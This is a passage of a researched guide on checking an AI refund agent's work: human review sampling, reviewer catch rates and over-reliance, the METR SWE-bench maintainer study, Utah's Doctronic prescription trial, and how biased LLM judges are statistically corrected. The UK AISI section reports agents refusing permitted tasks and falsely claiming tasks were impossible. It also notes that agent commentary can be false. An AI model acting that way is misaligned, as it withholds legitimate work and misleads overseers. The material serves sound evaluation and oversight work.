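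| Design | Cases reviewed | Errors left | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every output | 10,000 | 200 | How many errors reviewers notice |
| Review risky outputs | 1,500 | 350 | The error rate among risky cases |
| Sample at random afterwards | 200 | 494 | The overall error rate, once it allows for missed errors |
| Let customers object | Every complaint | 400 | Which errors customers notice and contest |

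Requiring human approval for every case prevents the most errors, but it takes 500 hours a month at three minutes a case, and 2% of requests are still handled incorrectly. The reviewers' 300 rejections aren't enough to determine the agent's error rate, because perfect reviewers would also reject 300 cases if the agent made only 300 errors.

Reviewing only the risky outputs prevents half as many errors as reviewing all of them, for 15% of the work. This depends on a good rule for choosing which outputs to review, and tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the agent's own confidence may be a poor one. The error rate among the reviewed outputs also overstates the agent's overall error rate, because one in six of the outputs chosen for review is wrong, compared with about one in 34 of the rest.

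Only the random sample gives an estimate of the overall error rate, because every request has the same chance of selection. Staff correct just six errors a month by reviewing it. But the sample has 200 cases instead of 10,000, so they can spend fifteen minutes on each and finish in 50 hours.

Customers know things that the shop's records don't show, for example that the courier left the parcel with the wrong neighbour. But someone who receives a refund by mistake rarely reports it. In this example the shop would hear of 100 errors, all of them refusals, and might conclude that the agent is wrong 1% of the time.

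The shop can combine the designs, for instance by having staff approve risky outputs before release and also check a random sample of all requests. The sample must include cases that the rule did not mark, so that staff can find out what the rule misses.

### When a sample comes back clean

Suppose the agent improves and makes errors on only 1% of requests. The chance that 200 random cases contain at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If reviewers notice 60% of errors, they will find errors in 0.6% of cases on average, and the chance of finding any falls to 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰, or 70%. The shop's review would then find no errors in about three months out of ten, even though the agent makes 100 a month.

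The sample also understates the error rate when reviewers do find errors. If they find six in 200 cases, the observed rate is 3%. If they catch only 60% of errors, dividing by that catch rate gives an estimate of 5%. The shop has to know the catch rate to make this correction, and it can't learn it from ordinary reviews, because they don't show how many errors every reviewer missed.

### How to run the review

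Reviewers need a written standard. Live cases have no reference answer, so the standard must include steps for reaching one. For example, it should require reviewers to check the carrier's record before accepting that a customer asked too late. It should also list the reasons for rejecting a decision, so the shop can count wrong amounts separately from clumsy wording.

The evidence should appear next to the output. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary, such as "customer's photo shows no damage", can check whether the summary supports the decision, but not whether the summary is accurate. That requires the photo, the order, the carrier's record and the policy. If these are in another program, a reviewer with three minutes per case will often skip them.

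Two people should independently review a share of the cases. Suppose they both pass 88 out of 100, both reject four, and disagree on eight, with each of them alone rejecting four. They agree on 92%, which sounds high. But each passes 92% of cases, so they would agree on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.46, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The eight disputed cases are the most useful ones to discuss, because they usually expose a gap in the standard.

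A second reviewer also catches errors, but fewer than if the two reviewers' misses were independent, because people tend to miss the same errors. If two people each miss 40% of errors independently, together they miss 16% and catch 84%. Now suppose half the errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are subtle and each catches 25%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only about 72%. For subtle errors, better evidence may help more than another reviewer.

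Blinding keeps a reviewer's opinion of the agent out of the verdict. The shop can mix the agent's decisions with decisions by staff, show them in the same layout, and leave out who made each one. This also gives a fair comparison with current staff, which the specification requires. Blinding won't work perfectly if the agent's messages have a recognisable style.

To measure the catch rate, the shop can take cases with known answers, change the decisions to wrong ones, and add them to the reviewers' queue. These planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, such as refusing a refund for a lost parcel. Reviewers will catch obvious mistakes more often, so planting those would make the measured catch rate too high. Reviewers should know that the shop plants errors but not which cases contain them, and the software must stop planted decisions from reaching a customer or the payment system.

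If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. Using this range to correct the count of six errors in the sample of 200 gives a true error rate for the agent between 4.1% and 6.5%, before allowing for chance in the sample itself. Fifty planted errors can therefore expose a review that catches almost nothing, but they are too few for a precise correction.

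Reviewers need the authority to reject. A rejection should stop the payment or the message without a manager's consent, and the shop shouldn't judge reviewers by how many cases they clear per hour, since a rejection takes longer than an approval. Long runs of approvals are a warning sign. If the agent makes errors in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of them, the reviewer should reject about three cases in 100 and would pass 200 in a row only about 0.2% of the time. A run that long suggests that the agent has become much better or that the reviewer has stopped looking.

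### Leaning on the agent's answer

A reviewer who sees the agent's decision first may accept it even when they would have decided differently on their own. This is called over-reliance, or automation bias. For example, the agent writes "refused, no delivery within the last 30 days", and the reviewer checks the dates, finds them correct and moves on without asking whether the parcel arrived.

The shop can measure over-reliance with a small experiment. It takes cases with settled answers, including some the agent got wrong, and randomly assigns reviewers to see either the file alone or the file and the agent's decision. Suppose reviewers who see only the file decide 90% of cases correctly, whether or not the agent got them right, while those who also see the agent's decision are correct in 97% of the cases the agent got right but only 60% of those it got wrong. The drop from 90% to 60% in the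 cases the agent got wrong measures over-reliance.

Overall accuracy would not show this effect. If the agent is right 95% of the time, reviewers who see its decisions are right in 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% of cases, or 95.2%. The agent's advice seems to help them, since they get only 90% right alone, but their accuracy is barely higher than the agent's own 95%. The shop would be paying for 500 hours of review a month to reduce the number of errors from 500 to 485.

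The gain is so small because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. They miss 200 of the agent's errors, but they also reverse 285 of its 9,500 correct decisions. If *e* is the agent's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that reviewers fix and *f* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse, review reduces the total only when

*s* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If an agent gets 5% of decisions wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly reverse fewer than about 3.2% of the correct decisions. If the agent's error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to about 0.6%. Review that helped with a mediocre agent can therefore add more errors than it removes with a good one, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

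The shop can avoid most of this harm by having a second person check each rejection, which in the example would mean 585 cases a month. Asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's should reduce over-reliance, but it takes more time, so it suits the random sample better than a review of all 10,000 cases.

### What maintainers found in code that passed its tests

Software development offers a good measure of what human review adds to automated checks. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code) for each issue, and automated tests determine whether it resolves the issue. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the test results with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts.

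METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted. Nearly all the model patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. For each one, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and rated their confidence and how close the patch was to being acceptable.

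The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been merged into the real project. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted for 34% of issues would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points before it. Even after adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

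Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, which a user might never notice. But the maintainers also found patches that broke other code or didn't solve the original problem, despite passing tests meant to catch those failures. The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue where this had happened.

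The adjustment is based on only 47 human patches. This gives an interval of about 54% to 80% for the maintainers' true acceptance rate, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. If the true rate were 54%, the gap would shrink to roughly 15 points. The setting was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers worked without their usual automated tools and may have recognised some of the old human patches.

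METR does not conclude that the models could not do acceptable work, because each agent had only one attempt, while a human developer usually revises after comments. Newer models may also do better. The more lasting result is that tests and reviewers check for different faults. The shop's ledger check resembles the tests, since it can pass a refund of the right amount even if the agent misstated the policy to justify it.

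The 68% is also a reason for caution about human review, because experienced maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. Many of these disagreements were narrow, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptance. A review form with only "accept" and "reject" would not have recorded this, so the shop should also ask reviewers how serious each fault is.

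### Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label. The system looks up the patient's prescription history in Surescripts, a database of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It covers about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances.

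#### From full review to sampling

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review fewer prescription renewals in each successive stage. For the first 250 patients, they check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it goes there. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the system passed to physicians.

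Other accounts describe the stages differently. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the 250 and 1,000 requests are counted separately for each group of medicines. That would be a stronger design, because a good record with allergy tablets is weak evidence of how the system handles heart drugs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewers check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

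Full review in the first phase protects patients and produces evidence, but 250 patients is a small sample. By the rule of three, even if 250 cases contained no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The agreement lists measures for deciding when to move to the next phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but the list sets no threshold for any of them. The state and the company could therefore decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

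The last phase has a different weakness. It sets the sample as a percentage of cases, but a sample's precision depends on the number of cases in it. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, or about 257 a month. Even if every request led to a renewal, a 5–10% sample would contain only 13 to 26 cases. If 2% of renewals were unsafe, a month's sample would have only a 23% to 41% chance of including at least one. The same percentages would give the refund shop 500 to 1,000 cases. A minimum number of reviews would suit a small programme better than a percentage.

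#### What the physicians found

Results for the first five months came from Doctronic's own physicians. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

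The 97% figure is generous because a second physician saw only the cases where the first had objected, so a second opinion could only change an objection to an approval. If two physicians each independently approved an unsafe renewal half the time, at least one would approve it in three cases out of four. To get a fair figure, Doctronic would have to send some of the approved cases to a second physician as well.

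The physicians also judged the renewals using only the information the AI had gathered. They could notice a worrying answer, but they would miss, for example, a blood test from last month that nobody had mentioned. If they saw the system's recommendation before forming their own view, some of the 91% may reflect over-reliance on it.

The physicians agreed with 69% of the system's decisions to pass a case to them on clinical grounds, and called the other 31% overly cautious. If those rates held for all the cases it did not approve, overall agreement was about 85%, with a kappa of roughly 0.6. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might serve patients well, but the tuned system would need new evidence, because the physicians had reviewed a more cautious version.

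Nonalgorithmic reports later figures that journalists obtained from the state, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the system over safety. If the reviews covered about 600 renewals, that is roughly 2%. This is evidence that review helps, at least when it happens before the pharmacy gets the prescription. Ten volunteer clinicians are now examining the company's results for the state.

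About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

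#### The critics

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the trial's immediate suspension, arguing that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection to the first phase but not to the later ones. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects specifically to approvals that a physician doesn't review at the time.

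Nonalgorithmic quotes other critics, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The same limit applies to a reviewer who reads only the system's file.

The state's analysis partly supports them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts that a full health record is most informative in long-term illness, which the trial treats. But it argues that the fair comparison is with ordinary practice, where a covering doctor may approve a queue of renewals with little individual review and pharmacists can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. It recommends encouraging patients to share their records, without requiring it.

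The comparison with ordinary practice is reasonable, and a study could test it by sending the same requests to the AI and to ordinary clinics. The memorandum's other main argument, that the list of medicines already excludes those needing routine laboratory monitoring, is weaker. The memorandum itself proposes requiring recent laboratory results before renewing several medicines on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban. It also proposes removing the heart drug flecainide from the list. These proposals would change the specification, and physicians who checked renewals only against the original rules might never have suggested them.

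### Reading the transcripts

Most reviewers see only the final output, where very different failures can look the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports what the institute learned from the full records of 6,390 runs, in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks. Each task required the agent to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. A pass rate alone would have made every failure look like the same lack of skill.

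The transcripts showed several causes of the low scores. One agent refused to carry out the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents gave up easily on difficult tasks, and in around 30% of their messages they said in effect that the task was impossible with the information provided. Every agent was instructed to call a tool on each turn, but two did so less than half the time. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that these agents lacked hacking skills, even though some had barely tried.

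The refund agent may have wrongly refused a refund because it misread the photograph, stopped when the carrier's service returned an error, or never opened the carrier's record. The customer gets the same message in each case, but the first fault may need a better model, the second a retry in the surrounding code, and the third a change to the prompt. Reviewers should note the first step at which each run went wrong and count the causes. They should give more weight to the recorded tool calls and results than to the agent's commentary, which may be false.

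Reading transcripts is slow, and many of the institute's were as long as a novel. A refund case is much shorter, so a member of staff could read 30 random transcripts in a day or two. A sample of that size has a 96% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one run in ten. The chance is only 3% for a fault that affects one run in 1,000, which would still reach ten customers a month.

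## Output review by models and fixed rules

Software can check all 10,000 refund cases each month, whereas a person needs a day or two to read 30. Some checks are fixed rules, which always give the same result for the same output, and others use a second language model as a judge. The shop should apply the rules first, because they cost almost nothing to run and anyone can see why an output failed.

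### What fixed rules catch

The simplest rules cover format. Each message to a customer should contain an order number, and none should contain an unfilled placeholder such as "[customer name]". Range checks catch impossible values, such as a delivery date in the future. Recalculation catches bad arithmetic. If a customer bought three shirts at 20 each with a 10% discount and returns two, code can calculate the refund as 36 and reject a message that promises 40. Code can also enforce policy limits, such as requiring staff to decide all claims above 300. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent, for example, limits payments to 100 and conversations to ten turns.

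Rules like these reliably catch an error if somebody has written down the condition it breaks and the records contain the relevant facts, but they miss all other errors. For example, if the agent refuses a refund because "the photo shows damage from a fall", the message can pass every check above even though the photo shows a faulty handle.

Rules can also reject good outputs. A rule that looks for "30 days" will reject a message that says "thirty days". The shop can avoid most of these errors by having the agent put amounts and dates in separate fields. Code can then check the fields and insert them into the message.

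Fixed rules can only partly check claims against a source. If the agent has to quote the policy clause it relied on, code can confirm that those words are in the current policy, but not that the clause supports the decision. NIST is developing tools called evaluation probes to check for this kind of support. The test system in NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* searches a collection of trusted documents, writes a report with citations and runs the probes on every citation. Each probe is an LLM judge with a strict rubric. One checks faithfulness (whether the source supports the claim), another completeness (whether the text captures the source's full message), and another sufficiency (whether the source is strong enough evidence for the claim).

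If the refund agent's message cited the 30-day limit but left out the exception for lost parcels, it would fail on completeness. A blurred photo would be insufficient evidence that the customer dropped the kettle. An organisation can run the probes while the agent works or afterwards, and they save each verdict and the reasons for it in an audit trail. NIST's description gives no error rates, so a deployer would have to measure how often the probes are right.

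### How an LLM judge works

The judge's prompt contains the output, instructions for judging it and usually some evidence. The instructions normally include a rubric, which lists what to check and what earns each score. "Is this a good message?" is a poor rubric because the model has to supply its own standard. "Does the stated amount match the ledger?" and "Do the carrier's records support the stated reason?" are much better. The prompt should include the ledger and the carrier's records, since judges that read only an agent's account did badly at spotting false successes.

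For stored test cases, the judge's prompt can also include a reference answer that staff have already settled on, so the judge can compare the output with it. Live requests have no reference answer. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs. This helps the shop choose between two versions of the agent's prompt, but the better output may still be unacceptable. A panel combines several verdicts, from different models or from repeated runs of one model, usually by majority vote.

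### Measured biases

Position bias is the easiest to measure, because a tester only has to swap the two answers and see whether the verdict changes. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff's *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) did this with 439 pairs and subtracted the changes that happened when the same prompt was sent twice. The swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for each of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

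Not every recent model has improved this much. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older families of open-weight models and found reversals in 55.4% of pairs. Random guessing would reverse only about half of the verdicts, so these judges were often choosing by position. A shop can cancel the effect by asking in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie.

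The effect of length on judges' scores has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding, sometimes so heavily that they preferred the worse answer. Judges also seem to measure wordiness crudely. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with raw response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. A developer who shortens the refund agent's messages may therefore raise its score without improving its explanations.

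Tone can affect judges' ratings even when the content is the same. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave judges confident and hedged versions of job-interview answers with identical technical content. In this small test of an older model, Llama 70B credited 7 of 11 confident answers with at least a basic understanding and praised five of them highly, but it credited none of the hedged ones with a clear understanding. Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional tone still swayed the 2026 judges. However, the rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, in which case the judges were partly right to mark them down.

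Favouritism towards a judge's own model family is harder to measure, because a Qwen judge that often picks Qwen's answers may simply be right. Awuni and colleagues compared four model families, and Qwen's answers were the strongest. They therefore looked at how much support the same answers received from different judges. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote the answers gave them 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did, and human ratings of quality did not explain the difference. The models were fairly old, but choosing a judge from a different developer than the agent's is an easy precaution.

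Panels of judges help less than one might expect. They can average out one judge's quirks, but judges tend to make the same mistakes, and a panel can't average out a bias that all its members share. When Yang and colleagues took one, three and five votes from a small Qwen model on one benchmark, its accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

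### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

Once the shop has a rubric, it has to turn it into a prompt. For the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways to do this:

- Single rubric puts the whole rubric in one prompt and asks for a score.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- List of items asks about one required element at a time and adds up the scores.
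- Criteria decomposition has a model split the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- DSPy, a software tool, adjusts the prompt automatically to reduce errors on practice examples, which in this study came from another model.

Experts had already scored the outputs in all four benchmarks: 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 596 responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers about laboratory biology (BioTAQ) and 70 records of agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores, adjusted for the length of each scale, with zero meaning perfect agreement.

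| Benchmark | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Criteria decomposition | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.134 | 0.131 | – | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| HarmBench | 0.098 | 0.436 | – | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| BioTAQ | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | – | 0.122 |
| TwistDNA | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | – | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or very nearly best every time. Weaker models sometimes did better taking one item at a time, which cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on BioTAQ from 0.263 to 0.155.

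RAND's headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric with older or smaller grading models, not with the other four methods. Some of the elaborate methods may have failed because of one bad prompt. With DSPy, four of the five models had identical error on TwistDNA, which suggests the adjusted prompt influenced the scores more than the model did. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

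Dev and colleagues also asked three non-specialists to grade essays and three others to grade biology answers. Their errors were 0.159 and 0.187 respectively, both higher than GPT-4.1's, but only the essay result was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between individual graders. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. A single rubric is a sensible starting point for the shop, and anything more complicated should first do better on the shop's own labelled cases.

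### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Benchmark results don't show how often the judge is wrong about the shop's messages. To find out, the shop draws 500 of the month's 10,000 messages at random, and staff label each acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the judge's verdict.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 441 | 9 | 450 |
| Unacceptable | 20 | 30 | 50 |

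The judge agrees with staff on 94.2% of messages, but it passes 40% of the unacceptable ones. Sensitivity here is the share of acceptable messages that the judge passes, 441 of 450 or 0.98, and specificity is the share of unacceptable messages that it fails, 30 of 50 or 0.60. (For a reviewer whose task is to flag errors, the two terms change places.)

Over the whole month, the judge passes 92% of messages. Some of those passes are mistakes, and some of its failures are too. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the reported rate is the sum of correct and mistaken passes:

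reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have long used to correct for imperfect medical tests:

true pass rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the shop, this is (0.92 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.58, or about 89.7%. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below about 95% and too low when it is above that. For example, if every message were acceptable, the judge would pass only 98% of them.

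The corrected rate also needs a wider interval. With 10,000 verdicts, the raw 92% has a margin of only ±0.5 percentage points, which ignores the uncertainty about the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that adds the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The formula gives an interval of about 86% to 93%, and more than half of the variance comes from having only 50 unacceptable messages in the sample.

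An alternative is to resample the data by computer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. On labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. Each of 10,000 rounds drew new values for both rates and a new sample of papers, so the final interval included uncertainty about the model's accuracy and about the sampling of papers.

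The 500 labels alone give an estimate of 90.0% with a margin of ±2.6 points, narrower than the corrected judge's ±3.3, so the shop would have done better to use only the labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can be more precise than the same number of human labels, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, reached the required level, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on an easier benchmark.

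### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the same verdicts and labels more efficiently. It takes the judge's average over all the messages and uses the labelled sample to estimate how far off that average is. In the shop's sample, the judge passes 92.2% of messages and staff pass 90.0%, so the judge's rate is 2.2 points too high. Subtracting this from the judge's 92.0% for the whole month gives 89.8%. A refinement called PPI++ puts less weight on the judge's verdicts when they are less informative, and here it gives 89.9%.

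| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 92.0% | ±0.5, but biased |
| 500 human labels alone | 90.0% | ±2.6 |
| Correction formula | 89.7% | ±3.3 |
| PPI++ | 89.9% | ±2.0 |

How many labels this saves depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With *n* labels among *N* judged outputs, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the equivalent number of human labels as

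*n* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*)).

In the shop's sample, *ρ*² is about 0.42, so 500 labels combined with the judge's scores are as informative as about 830 labels alone. In Arawjo's simulations, the gain became worthwhile at a *ρ*² of about 0.4. Below 0.2, the judge added almost nothing to the labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system under comparison. The shop also has to write and adjust the judge's prompt using cases outside the labeled sample, or the correction will be too small.

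Arawjo's simulations show that skipping the correction is unsafe even when the judge agrees closely with people, which is when many researchers skip it. When two systems were equally good but the judge was biased, tests on the raw scores could still find a difference in about 37% of cases with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a level most readers would find reassuring. For ratings on a scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because close agreement leaves little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

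### When the outputs change

The correction formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the new outputs as for the labelled ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that it also assumes the judge does better than random guessing. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Most of its applications to AI evaluation also require a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

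These assumptions fail in different ways. Suppose the agent gets worse in November and only 80% of its messages are acceptable, but the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge passes 86.4% of the messages, and the correction formula recovers the true 80%. PPI++ with October's labels gives about 86%, because those labels no longer represent the agent's work.

Now suppose the developer has also replaced the agent's model, and the new model writes more persuasive bad messages, so the judge's specificity drops from 0.60 to 0.40. The judge now passes 90.4% of messages. The correction formula gives 87% as the share of good messages and PPI++ gives 89%, but the true share is still 80%. The developer could discover this error only by collecting new labels.

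*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a real case that was worse. Two judges graded answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12 or 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 22 or 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. The shared rates were wrong because the judges graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at about 14 points.

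Fiedler recommends checking the denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, separately for each system, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. For Gemma's biology answers, the denominator was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.58 in the shop's example. A deployer that replaces its judge can run the new judge on the messages already labelled, but if it replaces its agent, it needs labels for the new agent's messages.

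### Using a judge to block outputs

So far, the shop has used the judge only to measure average quality, and it could correct that average for the judge's mistakes. If the shop uses the judge to hold back messages before customers see them, each mistake affects somebody, and a statistical correction can't undo it.

At the rates above, the judge would hold about 800 of the 10,000 messages, of which about 620 would be unacceptable and 180 acceptable. It would let another 410 unacceptable messages go out. At three minutes each, staff could review the held messages in 40 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. But if the agent improved until only 1% of its messages were unacceptable, the judge would hold about 200 acceptable messages and 60 unacceptable ones, so more than three-quarters of the held messages would be false alarms.

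At the prices and speeds that Lukassen and colleagues measured, 10,000 verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge would cost about $73, and each would take almost five seconds. A customer waiting for an email wouldn't notice that delay, but one on the telephone would. Reviewing flagged answers causes a longer delay, since a false alarm on Friday evening can hold up a correct answer until Monday.

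When seconds matter, a deployer might consider a typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no explanation. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models, which typically cost 37 times less than the 2026 LLM judges and were six times faster. However, they were more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. This is a serious weakness for a shop that often sends apologies.

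Blocking messages that fail the judge's review also means the shop can no longer use the judge to measure quality. If the agent rewrites each failed message until it passes, the judge's pass rate on sent messages becomes 100%, and the remaining errors are the ones it can't detect. The shop then has to measure quality by having people label a random sample of the messages it sent.

### When to send a case to a person

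Some cases should go to staff whatever the judge's verdict, including those on the specification's hand-over list and those where the output breaks a fixed rule and the agent can't correct it. Messages unlike anything in the labelled sample, such as the first ones in a new language, should also go to staff, because the judge's error rates for them are unknown.

For the rest, the shop can compare costs. Suppose a review costs 2, a wrong refusal costs 25 and reviewers catch 60% of errors. A refusal is worth reviewing if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 2 / (0.60 × 25), or about 13%. For a payment, where an error costs 60, the threshold is about 6%.

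The judge's own confidence is not a safe estimate of that chance. One typed decision model's average confidence in its verdicts was 90%, but it was right in only 67% of cases. The shop should instead group its labelled cases by the judge's confidence and count the wrong verdicts in each group. Confidence is still useful for ranking cases. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, irrelevant cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone was an exception and reversed even confident verdicts.

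Staff should also keep reviewing a random sample of the messages that the judge passes, because the shop can't estimate the judge's specificity without it. When these rules produce more cases than staff can review properly, the shop should raise the cost threshold and accept that more errors will get through.

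## Validation in real use: shadow running, staged release and controlled trials

The shop can sample and review the agent's decisions to learn how many are right, but that won't show whether the refund service improves once the agent takes over, because customers may write back more often, staff may work differently, and live records may arrive late. The shop can find out safely by giving the agent more responsibility in steps and deciding beforehand what would make it stop the agent at each step.

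| Step | Who decides live requests | What the shop can learn | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Staff. The agent works on stored cases from a site that had no part in building it. | Whether its accuracy carries over to a new place | Accuracy below the 95% criterion |
| Shadow running | Staff. Software logs the agent's decisions, and nothing acts on them. | How it does on current requests with live data | More than 2 points worse than staff, or too many hand-overs |
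| Staged release | The agent, for 1%, then 5%, then 20% of requests | Faults in payments, and how customers reply | A double payment, or a cluster of wrong payments |
| Randomised comparison | The agent or staff, by chance | Whether the agent causes better or worse results | Fewer requests resolved than by staff |
| Full use | The agent, except for hand-overs | How often rare failures happen | The limits that the shop sets for monitoring |

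### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

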